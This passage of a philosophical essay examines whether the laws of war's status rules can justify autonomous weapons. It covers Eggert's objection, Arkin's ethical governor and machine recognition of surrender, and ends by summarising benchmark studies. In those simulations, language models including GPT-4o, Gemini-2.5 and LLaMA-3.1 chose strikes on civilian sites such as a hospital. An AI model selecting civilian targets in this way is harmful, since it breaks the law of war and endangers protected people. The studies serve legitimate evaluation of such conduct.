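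| | Killed | Liable | Not liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the just side's machines | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| By the unjust side's machines | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Nobody has broken the law, and 12 of the 20 dead had kept their right to life.

If a proportion *p* of the unjust side's soldiers are liable, 10 + 10(1 − *p*) people die without being liable. McMahan thinks that virtually all unjust combatants are liable, which would make *p* close to 1 and the number close to 10. On Barry and Christie's view, blameless soldiers are not liable, so the number could approach 20 if the army is mostly deceived conscripts. It cannot fall below 10, because all ten of the just side's dead were fighting in justified defence.

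Better machines would not reduce the number much. If the just side's machines could detect liability, they would spare two conscripts. A machine that detected liability correctly would also never fire at the just side's soldiers, but an attacking army that believed in its cause would not build one, because it would tell its engineers that the defenders were liable.

If perfectly disciplined soldiers took the machines' place, followed the same rule and hit the same people, the number of wrongful deaths would still be 12. Real soldiers might well do worse, since some of them would shoot civilians or prisoners out of fear or anger. Counting wrongful deaths therefore gives no reason to allow soldiers to use the rule and forbid machines to use it. Eggert's objection needs the further premise that the law is justified in permitting those 12 deaths only because the killers have excuses, and that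 without excuses there would be nothing to weigh against the victims' rights.

Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions on permissible killing. One focuses on the killer's intentions, and the other on whether the target is liable to be killed. On the second view, even an agent who could not be held responsible might permissibly kill someone who was liable. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2016) likewise defends autonomous weapons by appeal to the structure of individual rights, and denies that responsibility is the crucial question. So if eight of the invaders in Eggert's case have lost their right not to be killed, it makes no difference to them whether their killer could have pleaded duress. But Eggert's case is about the other 12. If liability were all that mattered, nobody would be morally allowed to kill them, and the killer would have only a legal permission.

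But legal permissions don't usually rest on excuses. A court may acquit someone who commits a crime under threat, but the law doesn't therefore allow everyone to commit that crime. Otsuka similarly argued that excuses alone could not explain our reluctance to punish German soldiers after 1945. If the permission has other grounds, it may have support even where the killer has no excuse, so each of the five grounds needs a separate test.

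### The five grounds applied to a machine

A machine usually has no more information about liability than a soldier does, so a rule about visible features suits it for the same reason. This might change. Eggert notes that precision-guided weapons already make it easier to target individuals, and an army could load a machine with thousands of personal files, which a soldier could never search in a firefight. However, armies are more likely to keep files on generals than on cooks, and few files would show whether a conscript's excuse was good enough.

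Ignorance can also be a reason not to shoot. In *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* (2007), McMahan argues that when soldiers know so little, the risk of doing wrong counts in favour of refusing to fight. But a soldier who holds his fire in battle because he is unsure about the man in front of him may die for it. If a machine holds its fire, the army may lose only the machine, unless it is protecting people who would die if it didn't shoot. So a machine that knows as little as a soldier has the same reason to rely on uniforms if it is going to attack anyone, but a weaker reason to attack in the first place.

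One reason for soldiers to follow status rules is that no accepted authority can determine during a war which side's cause is just. This reason doesn't depend on who or what does the fighting, so it applies to machines too. If the law allowed only the just side to use autonomous weapons, both sides would use them. But this shows only that the law must treat both sides' machines alike, which it could do by forbidding them all.

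McMahan rejects a general ban on killing enemy soldiers because it would leave the victims of aggression no legal right to fight back. A ban on autonomous weapons would still leave them their soldiers, rifles and tanks, as the ban on poison gas does, though the comparison isn't perfect. A small country facing a large army might need machines to make up for the soldiers it lacks, and a ban would then hurt the defenders more than the invaders. But whether defenders need these weapons has to be decided on the evidence, and the absence of a court does not settle it.

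Reciprocity depends on people's expectations, and a machine has none. It will not refuse to surrender for fear of a trial, or shoot prisoners in revenge. But the people who launch it do have expectations. If the law treated every officer who sent a machine to fight for an unjust cause as a criminal, those officers would have less to lose by programming it to ignore white flags, and less reason to end the war. The need for reciprocity therefore remains, but it depends on the conduct of fewer people, since an army that had replaced most of its infantry with machines would have fewer soldiers whom the threat of punishment could make more desperate.

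Waldron's demand for simple rules does not extend to machines. A machine doesn't panic, and checking twenty conditions need not take it noticeably longer than checking one. Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges* (2019), draw from Waldron the more general lesson that a rule can help people only if they can follow it despite their weaknesses. Machines have different weaknesses. A machine might recognise a uniform from a great distance but fail to recognise a man trying to surrender.

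Machines may therefore need simple rules, but those rules don't have to resemble the uniform rule. Leveringhaus thinks that armies may prefer autonomous weapons that attack tanks, missiles or submarines, because these are easier to identify than people. A rule that let a machine attack only tanks would be simpler for it to follow than the uniform rule, and would usually spare the cook.

Eggert's best case concerns fairness to frightened people. Nobody has lied to the machine or threatened its family, and it has no life to defend, so a law that forbade it to fire at the gunner would not be unfair to it. But the machine may be protecting frightened people, such as an invading conscript in a trench guarded by an automatic gun. If it would be unfair to punish him for firing back with his rifle, it is hard to see why punishing him for switching on the gun would be fair. A machine that hunts the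 gunner a hundred kilometres from the nearest invader protects nobody like him. At most, fairness would support permitting some defensive uses of machines, which is much narrower than the uniform rule's permission to attack any enemy soldier at any time.

Eggert is therefore right that part of the case for the rules depends on human frailty and does not extend to machines, but she goes too far in concluding that none of it does. One of the reasons she lists is the difficulty of determining whose cause is just, and that is no easier when a machine does the shooting. She also mentions, but sets aside, the fear that holding soldiers responsible for the justice of their wars would destabilise a fragile system. That fear is about how states would react to a change in the law, and they might react badly whether their armies were made up of people or machines.

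The reasons for soldiers to follow status rules extend to machines better for the ban on attacking civilians than for the permission to attack soldiers. Exceptions to the ban would be as open to abuse in a machine's software as they are in the field. An invading army that could program its machines to kill "liable" civilians would soon label civilians on the defending side as liable. Eggert says that we should not jeopardise the legal ban on attacking civilians, but she objects to letting machines kill soldiers simply because they are soldiers.

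### Is the machine only a means?

A supporter of the permissive argument could reply that Eggert should look for the excuses in the person who uses the weapon. An artillery shell feels no fear either, yet nobody infers that the law should forbid soldiers to fire shells at conscripts, because the law applies to the person who fires them. On this view an autonomous weapon is a more complicated shell, launched by a human commander who does not know whether the cook is liable.

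Writers who disagree about autonomous weapons accept parts of this picture. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that machines cannot choose their own principles and "inherit their goals from us", and that they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. The law also addresses people and states. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, as quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), puts the duty to distinguish on "the Parties to the conflict".

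Leveringhaus adds that an autonomous weapon needs someone to program its mission before it can do anything. He admits that nobody may be able to predict which tank a machine will attack, or when. But the people who deployed it knew it was unpredictable and decided to take the risk, so he thinks they are still responsible for the result. If no individual could be blamed, the state would still be accountable for what happened.

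Eggert anticipates the reply and answers that a law may be justified in governing human soldiers without being justified in governing robots. That is true, but it shows only that the permission might not extend to machines, whereas her opponent claims to have explained why it does. She also maintains that we must work out when a machine may justly harm someone before we can work out when a person may justly use the machine. This order makes sense if the machine's choice of target is an act with its own conditions of justice, but if the choice is only part of what the commander does, there is just one act to judge.

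In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow finds a similar choice in the argument that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the people they kill. The strongest form of that argument requires us to think that the robot does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which its commanders kill, what respect requires is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow thinks a convention is enough to support a ban on such weapons, but Eggert's objection does not appeal to convention. If the robot is only a means, she has to show that something is wrong with the commander's reliance on the rules.

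She could do that by looking at the commander's circumstances, which are usually better than a soldier's. He will rarely have to decide to launch a machine while under fire. He has time to think, a staff, legal advisers, and often intelligence that riflemen don't see. McMahan observes that the law already restricts liability for starting unjust wars to people with decision-making authority, whom it presumes to have competent legal counsel. An officer who programs a machine does not decide whether his country goes to war, but he is in a better position to ask questions than a conscript in a trench. His government may still have deceived or threatened him, and he knows no more about the cook's history than anyone else. But he cannot plead that he had two seconds to decide, and usually cannot plead that he would have died if he had done nothing.

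This improves Eggert's objection and also widens it. A pilot who flies an armed drone from an office in another country selects every target herself, so her weapon is not autonomous, but she too is safe from the people she attacks. If commanders of autonomous weapons may not rely on status rules because they lack a soldier's excuses, she seemingly may not either. Eggert could accept this, since she says that the problem would persist even if humans kept meaningful control over the weapons, and that human control might only ensure that machines obeyed a law that permits wrongful killing. But the objection would then depend on the attacker's safety from the enemy, so it would apply to some soldiers and not to every use of an autonomous weapon. It would not apply to a conscript who switches on an autonomous gun in his trench, for example, because he still has all of a soldier's excuses.

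### Raz's test and the commander's choice

By Raz's test, a rule has authority over a person if he would act better by following it than by relying on his own judgement. The test assumes that he has reasons to act and can accept a rule as binding. Neither is true of a machine, so the laws of war cannot have authority over it in Raz's sense, though they can have authority over the commander who decides whom to attack and whether to send soldiers or a machine.

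The reasons for following status rules extend fairly easily to the decision about whom a machine should attack. Haque's case for the rules rests on soldiers' poor judgement of liability and, as Parry and Viehoff explain, on their fear, hatred and biases, such as a tendency to exaggerate the other side's wrongdoing. A commander at a desk may be less afraid, but he can still be biased, and he still does not know who is liable. He would probably do worse by giving a machine his own list of liable people than by giving it the status rules.

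The rules do not specify whether a commander should send soldiers or a machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the defenders' commander wants to capture the supply depot where the cook works. A platoon would kill ten invaders, two of whom are not liable to be killed, and would lose three of its own soldiers, who are not liable either. A machine would kill the same ten invaders, and no defenders would die. Five people who are not liable would die if he sends the platoon, and two if he sends the machine.

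The case for the machine resembles an argument by Bradley Strawser that the essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog endorses. In 2010 Strawser defended remotely piloted drones with a principle of unnecessary risk: a commander in a just war should not expose soldiers to dangers that their task does not require. But the case for the machine depends on its accuracy. If it also mistook four civilian warehouse workers for soldiers, six people who were not liable would die, and the platoon would be the better choice.

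Parry and Viehoff think that Raz's test, at least as Haque uses it, is too easy to pass. They argue that even a rule that passes it does not bind a person if a third method, which he could use despite his weaknesses, would work better than either the rule or his own judgement. A soldier under fire may have no third method, but a commander with a machine often has several. The law allows him to be more careful than it requires, so he could set the machine to attack only people who are shooting, to attack only vehicles and weapons, or to wait for the cook to run away. A platoon that fought like this might be wiped out, but he can accept the risk of losing a machine. If the defenders could take the depot in this way, the uniform rule would not settle whom their machine should attack, even though it would still be a good rule for the platoon.

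The invaders' commander, by contrast, will kill people who have kept their rights whether he sends soldiers or a machine against the gunner's battery. Saving his own troops' lives is also a weaker reason to use the machine, since most of them are liable to be killed. Parry and Viehoff report Haque's argument that the laws of war can help even this commander. Killing civilians is usually worse than killing soldiers, because civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves, and because soldiers have often chosen to become lawful targets partly to draw fire away from them. An invader who obeys the law therefore commits less serious wrongs than one who does not. By the same reasoning, he should prefer a machine that reliably spares civilians to troops who may not. That choice would protect civilians but not the gunner, and the best course would be to call off the attack.

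He may not realise this if he believes that his war is just. Parry and Viehoff use an example to explain what relying on the rules would then amount to. Bella is a lifeguard who does not know about a hidden sandbank because she was too lazy to attend the training session that covered it. Three people are drowning, and she could have saved them all if she had known about the sandbank. A man on the beach directs her along it, and she saves two people, but the third drowns. She was right to obey him, because by then it was the best she could do. But she still wronged the third swimmer, and she is open to blame and to a claim for compensation.

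A commander who had the time and advisers to find out whether his war was just, but did not use them, is in a similar position. If he is going to fight, it is better to send a machine that follows the rules than troops that break them. But he cannot answer the gunner's complaint by pointing to the rules. The gunner may still destroy the machine or fire on the commander's headquarters, and if the gunner dies, the commander owes the family compensation.

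## How much of the status rules can a machine apply mechanically?

The permissive argument depends on machines being able to follow the status rules accurately, as does a commander's case for sending them instead of troops who may break the rules. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a machine, because they think it will miss the subtle cues that distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or a soldier who is still fighting from one who is surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports this objection but is more favourable, treating modern autonomous weapons, despite their limitations, as a step towards less brutal wars. The question is hard to settle for the rules as a whole because even the uniform rule involves several tests once the law's protections are added, and some are much easier to automate than others.

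### Six tests

Suppose the defenders send an autonomous weapon to the depot where the cook works. Before it fires at anyone, it would have to run the six tests in the table. Some need only detection of a physical feature, such as a shape or a colour. Others need inference about what someone is trying to do, based on his behaviour. Others need evaluation of whether the facts meet a standard that no sensor measures, such as whether a civilian's part in the fighting is "direct".

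| Test | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Is this a person? | Detection |
| Is he in enemy uniform? | Detection, if the two armies dress differently |
| Is he medical or religious personnel? | Detection of an emblem; evaluation if he has no emblem or may have lost his protection |
| Is he wounded, surrendering or captured? | Detection of some wounds; inference about intention for surrender; evaluation of whether he can still defend himself |
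| If he wears no uniform, is he taking a direct part in hostilities? | Inference about intention, and evaluation |
| Is there doubt? | A confidence score from the detector; evaluation of how much doubt is too much |

Finding people is the easiest part of applying the status rules. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) judged that even the best computer vision could not yet recognise objects reliably in real time while moving through varied surroundings in natural light, and he expected smoke and fog to make this harder. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then. The task is also well defined, because engineers can check whether the object in an image was a person.

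Sparrow thought that machines might also manage to identify enemy troops. In his example, a system counts every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm as an enemy soldier. Because this system detects guns rather than uniforms, it would miss the cook if he had left his rifle in the barracks, although the uniform rule lets the defenders attack him. It would also fire at a farmer with a shotgun and a medic with a pistol, both of whom the law protects. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, argued in a 2019 policy note that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data about his clothes, gestures, height and location.

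That is clearly right about the farmer. But when someone is wearing the full uniform of an enemy army, his clothes are usually good evidence of his status, and a machine could use a camera to look for them. This works less well when the armies look alike. In Ukraine both sides have worn similar camouflage, and soldiers have marked themselves with strips of coloured tape to tell friend from foe. Tape is easier to detect than a camouflage pattern, but anyone can put on the other side's colour. Legal status also depends on membership of the armed forces, and a uniform is only evidence of that, so a teenager wearing his brother's army jacket is still a civilian.

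A machine could detect the red cross or red crescent that medics often wear, and an army could load the positions of known hospitals into the machine's memory. But medics are protected because of their work, so a medic who has lost his armband is still protected. It is harder to tell when protection has ended. A machine that registered a shot from a hospital window would have to work out whether a guard was defending his patients or a sniper had moved in, and then find a way to give the people inside the warning the law requires.

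The protection of wounded soldiers depends on whether their wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, which is not always visible. Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in the fighting but not one asleep in his barracks. The two might look the same on a thermal camera. A wounded man who starts to crawl may be heading for cover or for his rifle.

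The test for people without uniforms is the hardest to apply mechanically. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines hostilities as the parties' collective use of means and methods of injuring the enemy, and direct participation as one person's specific involvement in hostile acts rather than in the general conduct of the war. The ICRC's 2009 guidance counts an act as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side at the other's expense. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a gun that is firing at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port is not. A sensor would register the same truck with the same load in both cases. Firing a gun is not always direct participation either, since a shopkeeper who shoots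 at looters is not fighting for either side.

Article 36 doubts that anyone can adequately encode concepts like direct participation or *hors de combat*, because applying them takes value judgements about particular circumstances. It also notes that lawyers still disagree about what direct participation means and how much evidence an attacker needs before treating a civilian as having lost protection, which leaves engineers without a settled legal rule to encode.

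To apply the last test, for doubt, software can give each identification a score and hold fire if the score is too low. But the score measures how closely an image resembles the images that engineers labelled as soldiers, and the teenager in the army jacket resembles them very closely. Someone also has to choose the minimum score, which the law does not specify. Article 36 worries that machines could weaken the rule in another way. If an army clears people out of an area so that its weapons can operate there, anyone who stays behind may have to show that he is not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker.

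An army could avoid the hardest test, whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, by programming its machine never to attack anyone without an enemy uniform. The machine would then give civilians more protection than the law requires, but fighters in civilian clothes could shoot at the army's troops without any risk from the machine. So a machine can apply the ban on attacking civilians fairly mechanically if its owners are willing to give up the exception for those who fight.

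A machine cannot use uniforms to identify medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender, because they wear the same uniform as the soldiers it is there to attack. A machine that ignored wounds and surrender would break the law, but one that spared everybody who might be wounded or surrendering would not fire at anyone who lay still. It may be harder for machines to tell which soldiers they can still lawfully attack than to tell soldiers from civilians, which is what the public debate is mostly about.

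### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ron Arkin, the roboticist whom Eggert quotes, and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described the first detailed design for encoding the law in a weapon. They called their program the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. The US Army Research Office supported the work. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon. It can block an attack, or change the weapon and the point of release to reduce the damage.

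It takes in the proposed attack, the sensors' findings, intelligence from the military's wider network, and a list of constraints. The sensors' report on each possible target includes a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain the system is. The constraints are either prohibitions, which come from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, or obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a plain English description and a logical formula. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property is triggered when the system has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions drawn from the laws of war stay in a permanent store that nobody can change without special two-key permission.

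Let λ be the system's certainty that the target is a combatant, and τ the minimum certainty set for the mission. The governor allows an attack only if all of these conditions hold:

1. λ is at least τ.
2. No prohibition is triggered.
3. At least one obligation is triggered.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected damage to civilians and buildings within the limit for a target of that importance.

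The governor blocks an attack unless every condition is met. When it blocks one, it reports the reason so that a commander or another part of the software can make a new plan. The third condition makes the governor stricter than the uniform rule, because the law must permit the attack and the mission's orders must also call for it.

For the last condition, the designers ranked targets from 1 to 5 by military importance. Rank 1 justified no collateral damage, rank 2 a low level, ranks 3 and 4 a medium level, and rank 5 a high level. The designers described these limits as purely hypothetical. The program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release point that does acceptable damage. If it finds none, it tries a less powerful weapon, and it stops when no weapons are left.

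The designers tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares the hospital and the flats, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

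The funeral shows the governor applying the rules mechanically. Some people would hesitate to bomb mourners, but the governor held fire only because of where the soldiers were standing. If they had buried their friend in an ordinary field, none of the constraints the designers published for these scenarios would have protected them. The uniform rule would not have protected them either, so the governor would have applied the law correctly by allowing the strike.

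A machine can apply the logic of the status rules more easily than it can establish the facts they depend on. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that much of his group's work used a standard form of logic and did not need to be deep, because so much was already explicit. That is plausible for a hospital marked on a map. But the governor can only apply the rules to facts supplied by sensors and intelligence reports, and its designers acknowledged assuming that machines would eventually be able to identify targets accurately. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the published procedure has the system reclassify him as a noncombatant and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner, but it does not specify how to recognise a surrender.

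The governor's first condition stops an attack when it is uncertain whether the target is a combatant. But nothing in the published procedure clearly stops an attack when it is uncertain whether a combatant has surrendered, because a prohibition blocks an attack only when the system has evidence that triggers it. An engineer could fix this by requiring positive evidence that the target had not surrendered, but it is hard to say what that evidence would be for a soldier sitting quietly in a trench.

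Article 36 calls the governor an imaginary "techno-fix" because it relies on better technology that nobody has specified yet. It also objects that such designs treat interpreting the law as computation. This is a good objection to a governor that decides who is taking a direct part in hostilities, but a much weaker one to a governor that keeps bombs away from listed hospitals, which takes only calculation.

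Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had finished the governor project, submitted it and received little or no feedback, and that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use it. He had also wanted a message to go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. His group later adapted the governor for health care.

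*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar architecture, in which rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans become clauses that a machine executes after a legal officer has reviewed them. For some classes of engagement, the system can use force only if every designated officer's software lock allows it. This is meant to apply the commander's judgement to every engagement before the system acts, without slowing the system down. But the paper's example mission plan is for a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and the paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later one. Like Arkin's governor, the architecture would depend on sensors to detect whether the conditions in its clauses were met.

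### Recognising surrender

Sparrow's 2015 article addresses the gap that the governor leaves by asking whether machines could tell when a target had surrendered. He grants that in some kinds of warfare they will be able to tell military targets from civilian ones. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't also recognize surrender, since humans can, but he expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

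Part of the difficulty is perception, since a machine must be able to tell that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands. The signals also vary between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to notice this, and he intends to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent or unreasonable. The third matters because surrender works a little like a promise. Under the right conditions, giving the signal is itself the act of surrendering, and it immediately turns a legitimate target into a protected person.

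A surrender signal may also be false. Pretending to surrender to gain an advantage is a form of perfidy, the abuse of the enemy's trust in the laws of war. If a machine accepted every signal, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it flew over and start fighting again when it left. A machine might learn to ignore signals from a unit that had faked a surrender before, but it would have to be very confident that both the earlier surrender and the new one were fake.

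Machines also cannot easily take prisoners. Sparrow argues that soldiers who surrender to a machine and are not collected within a reasonable time may rejoin the war without having cheated. Their enemies might then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he thinks would be disastrous.

Perfidy may be less of an obstacle than Sparrow suggests. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A machine could spare anyone who was unarmed and had his hands up, without deciding whether he really meant to surrender. Some enemies would exploit this by pretending to surrender, and the army using the machine would lose some battles as a result, but the machine would not be killing people who had surrendered in that way. So false surrenders give armies a reason not to want such a machine, but they don't show that it would break the law. The variety of signals is a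 more serious problem. A wounded man who can't raise his arms, or a group that waves a shirt from a cellar, may not match anything in the machine's list of surrender signals.

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to machines operated by people. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone's camera that he wanted to give up, and its pilots guided him to their lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that it had taken a position and captured Russian soldiers using only remotely operated drones and ground robots. These cases suggest that a person can recognise a surrender through a drone's camera and that an army can take prisoners without infantry on the spot, but they are not evidence that software could have recognised the gestures.

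Sparrow considers four ways around the problem. One is to make the machines ask a human for permission before they fire. This would work only if they asked before every attack, because a machine that asked only in doubtful cases would not ask about a surrender it had failed to notice. An army that required this would lose the advantages that make armies want autonomous weapons, such as the ability to fight without a radio link, and by the usual definition the weapons would no longer be autonomous.

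Another option is to let machines attack only people who are firing. Someone who is shooting has not surrendered, so the machine would only need to detect shooting, which is easier than recognising surrender. Sparrow objects that enemy soldiers would learn to stop shooting whenever a machine came near, as they would be entitled to do, and that the machine could not attack units that were moving or taking up positions. He grants that a weapon that silenced enemy guns just by flying overhead would still be useful.

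Soldiers could instead carry beacons that broadcast an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow can imagine this for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantryman, and certainly not for guerrillas. Beacons would also solve the problem only if states agreed that they were the only way to surrender to a machine. Anyone whose beacon was lost or broken could then not surrender to a machine.

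Sparrow's preferred solution is to use autonomous weapons only where surrender is easy to recognise. Tank crews typically reverse the turret, open the hatches and climb out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while the crew comes on deck, and warships use flags and lights. Aircraft in combat have no widely accepted way of surrendering. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry and irregular fighters in towns and jungles. This limits how much his solution can help the uniform rule, whose clearest targets are people on foot.

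How much the problem matters also depends on how long the machine operates alone. Sparrow compares a weapon on a tight leash to a torpedo. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship's crew surrendered during the run, their deaths would be a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked that the ship was a legitimate target. On a long leash, a machine might patrol a wide area for weeks and attack any warship it found. Nobody would have checked whether the crew had surrendered, and the machine could not reliably check either. Sparrow objects that a low average risk of hitting people who have surrendered may not satisfy what the attacker owes each person, and that the practice may come close to the forbidden order to give no quarter. He does not claim that either objection is decisive, and the second depends on whether the law requires armies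 to preserve the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

### Powerless enemies

Sparrow's machine has to understand the person in front of it. Umbrello and Wood argue that this would not be enough, because whether someone is *hors de combat* also depends on what his enemy can do. They start from Article 41, which protects anyone who is "in the power of an adverse Party". The ICRC's commentary adds that a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat* whether or not he has laid down his arms.

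In one of Umbrello and Wood's examples, set in the 1991 Gulf War, a column of coalition tanks meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no radio and nothing that could damage a tank, and no other coalition troops are nearby. They are healthy and have not tried to surrender. Umbrello and Wood think the tank crews may drive on, disarm them or take them prisoner, but may not simply kill them. If coalition soldiers are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis are even more outmatched, but they can kill the men on foot, so they are back in combat and the tanks may attack them.

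Umbrello and Wood infer that the test is whether someone is powerless, not whether he is defenceless. They need this distinction because armies routinely attack defenceless people, for example with artillery. They apply it to an autonomous drone on its way to kill an insurgent leader. If the drone passes over a heavily armed company that is isolated in the hills and cannot hurt it, the company is arguably *hors de combat*. If the same drone is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, the company is a legitimate target, even though nothing about the company itself has changed.

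Umbrello and Wood apply the same reasoning to territory. An army fighting its way into a city may treat all enemy fighters there as still in combat, unless they are surrendering or badly hurt, because they can harm civilians even when they cannot harm the attackers. Once the army holds the city, many more people are in its power. Control of districts may shift from day to day, so commanders would need to keep changing how their machines classify people. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single setting is adequate, even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to adjust it during operations.

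If Umbrello and Wood are right, the uniform rule becomes much harder to apply mechanically. A machine could no longer tell whether it may attack someone just by looking at him. It would also need to know what weapons could hurt it, which friendly troops or civilians were within the enemy's reach, and whether he had any way to rejoin the fight. They think such calculations are possible in principle but beyond present technology. The harder a machine is to damage, the fewer people it may attack when it operates alone. Oddly, its owners could regain permission to attack by sending vulnerable soldiers along with it.

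But their reading of the law is controversial, and they admit that reasonable people will disagree about when someone is in the enemy's power. They also raise a difficulty that they cannot answer directly. The law allows an attack on a train carrying tank crews to a distant front, although the crews may be defenceless and will not fight for some time. They reply that existing law is not fully coherent either, as the cases of the sleeping and the unconscious soldier show. They add that the crews would be out of combat if someone had destroyed every strong bridge between the train and the front.

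Who is protected depends on what counts as having power. If it includes harm that a soldier might do next week, the company in the hills is powerless only if it can never leave, and the law stays roughly as most people understand it. If only immediate harm counts, a large part of every army becomes protected whenever an invulnerable machine approaches. The cook cannot hurt the drone above his depot, but he feeds men who are killing people at the front. Umbrello and Wood sometimes ask whether a person can harm his enemy and sometimes whether he can contribute to the fighting, and the answers may differ for the cook.

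Even on the ordinary interpretation, some protections depend on a person's situation as well as his appearance. A man who has fallen into enemy hands, for example, is protected before anyone has tied him up or led him away. A machine that shared a battlefield with its own side's infantry would therefore need a way to identify people they had just captured.

### Language models choosing targets

Researchers have recently begun to test whether large language models respect the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model controlled all six fictional countries in an air conflict that lasted fourteen turns. On each turn, a country chose three actions from a list of thirty. Half were diplomatic moves and other steps short of a strike,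 and the rest were strikes on five military sites, five sites with both civilian and military uses, and five civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each model thirty times, ten in each of three regional settings.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
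| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 |

Every model chose civilian targets in some simulations. The only statistically reliable difference in the average number of civilian strikes was between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Gemini-2.5 attacked civilian sites in only five of its thirty simulations, but judging by the averages, it made about five such strikes in each of those. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the casualties from striking each dual-use or civilian target. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

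Drinkall cautions that the casualty figures are rough, that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there was no human group for comparison. The models have also been superseded, and none was fine-tuned for military use.

The results also give little evidence about whether machines can recognise protected people. The models chose between sites, not people, and although each site's name made plain what it was, they sometimes attacked the hospital. They failed to obey a rule whose application was already settled. A simple filter that removed the five civilian sites from the list would have prevented this, much as Arkin's governor blocks attacks near a hospital. So the study is a reason not to leave the status rules to a language model's discretion, but it isn't a reason to think that software cannot apply them. It is less clear what a filter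 should do about the dual-use sites, which all three models attacked about fifteen times or more per simulation. Whether those strikes are lawful depends on their military value and the harm they do, which you can't tell from the site's name.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, comes closer to real legal problems. It tests nine models on 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. The legal part includes dilemmas about human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. It measures separately how often a model mentions the applicable legal constraints and how often its recommendation complies with them, so it can detect when a model states a rule and then recommends breaking it.

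Li and colleagues report that the best commercial models followed the law well enough to be usable, a level they call functional compliance. Small models designed for limited hardware did far worse, with violation rates approaching 70%. Performance also became much worse when information was missing or when models were compressed to fit on small devices. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations. The researchers conclude that current models are not ready for autonomous use in high-stakes tactical situations.

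The gap between large and small models matters especially for autonomous weapons, because a weapon fighting without a radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre. It would have to carry its own model, within the limits of size and power that the weaker models in the test were designed for. Hardware may improve, but a small drone could not currently carry the models that gave the best results.

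*WARBENCH* is also set mostly in wars where the rule about uniforms helps least. Civil wars make up 40% of the scenarios, insurgencies 37%, and wars between states only 14%. This makes it a harder test of legal reasoning than a war between two uniformed armies would be. But the model reads a written description of every scenario, so it never has to work out from a blurred image whether a man beside a truck is a driver, a medic or a cook.

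## Does a soldier's permission to kill pass to a machine?

Many people would find it grotesque for a machine to hunt down and kill a soldier, even if it applied every status rule without error. Critics have struggled to explain why. A cruise missile also kills people the officer firing it has never seen, and few people think this alone makes it wrong to use. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), suggest that the difference is who holds the permission to kill. On their account, soldiers may kill each other because they have given each other permission, and nobody can give that permission to a machine.

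They wanted an objection that would hold even if machines won a just war with the fewest deaths among civilians and soldiers on both sides. So they supposed that a machine could recognise medics and surrendering soldiers, and asked whether something would still be wrong with using it.

### The martial contract

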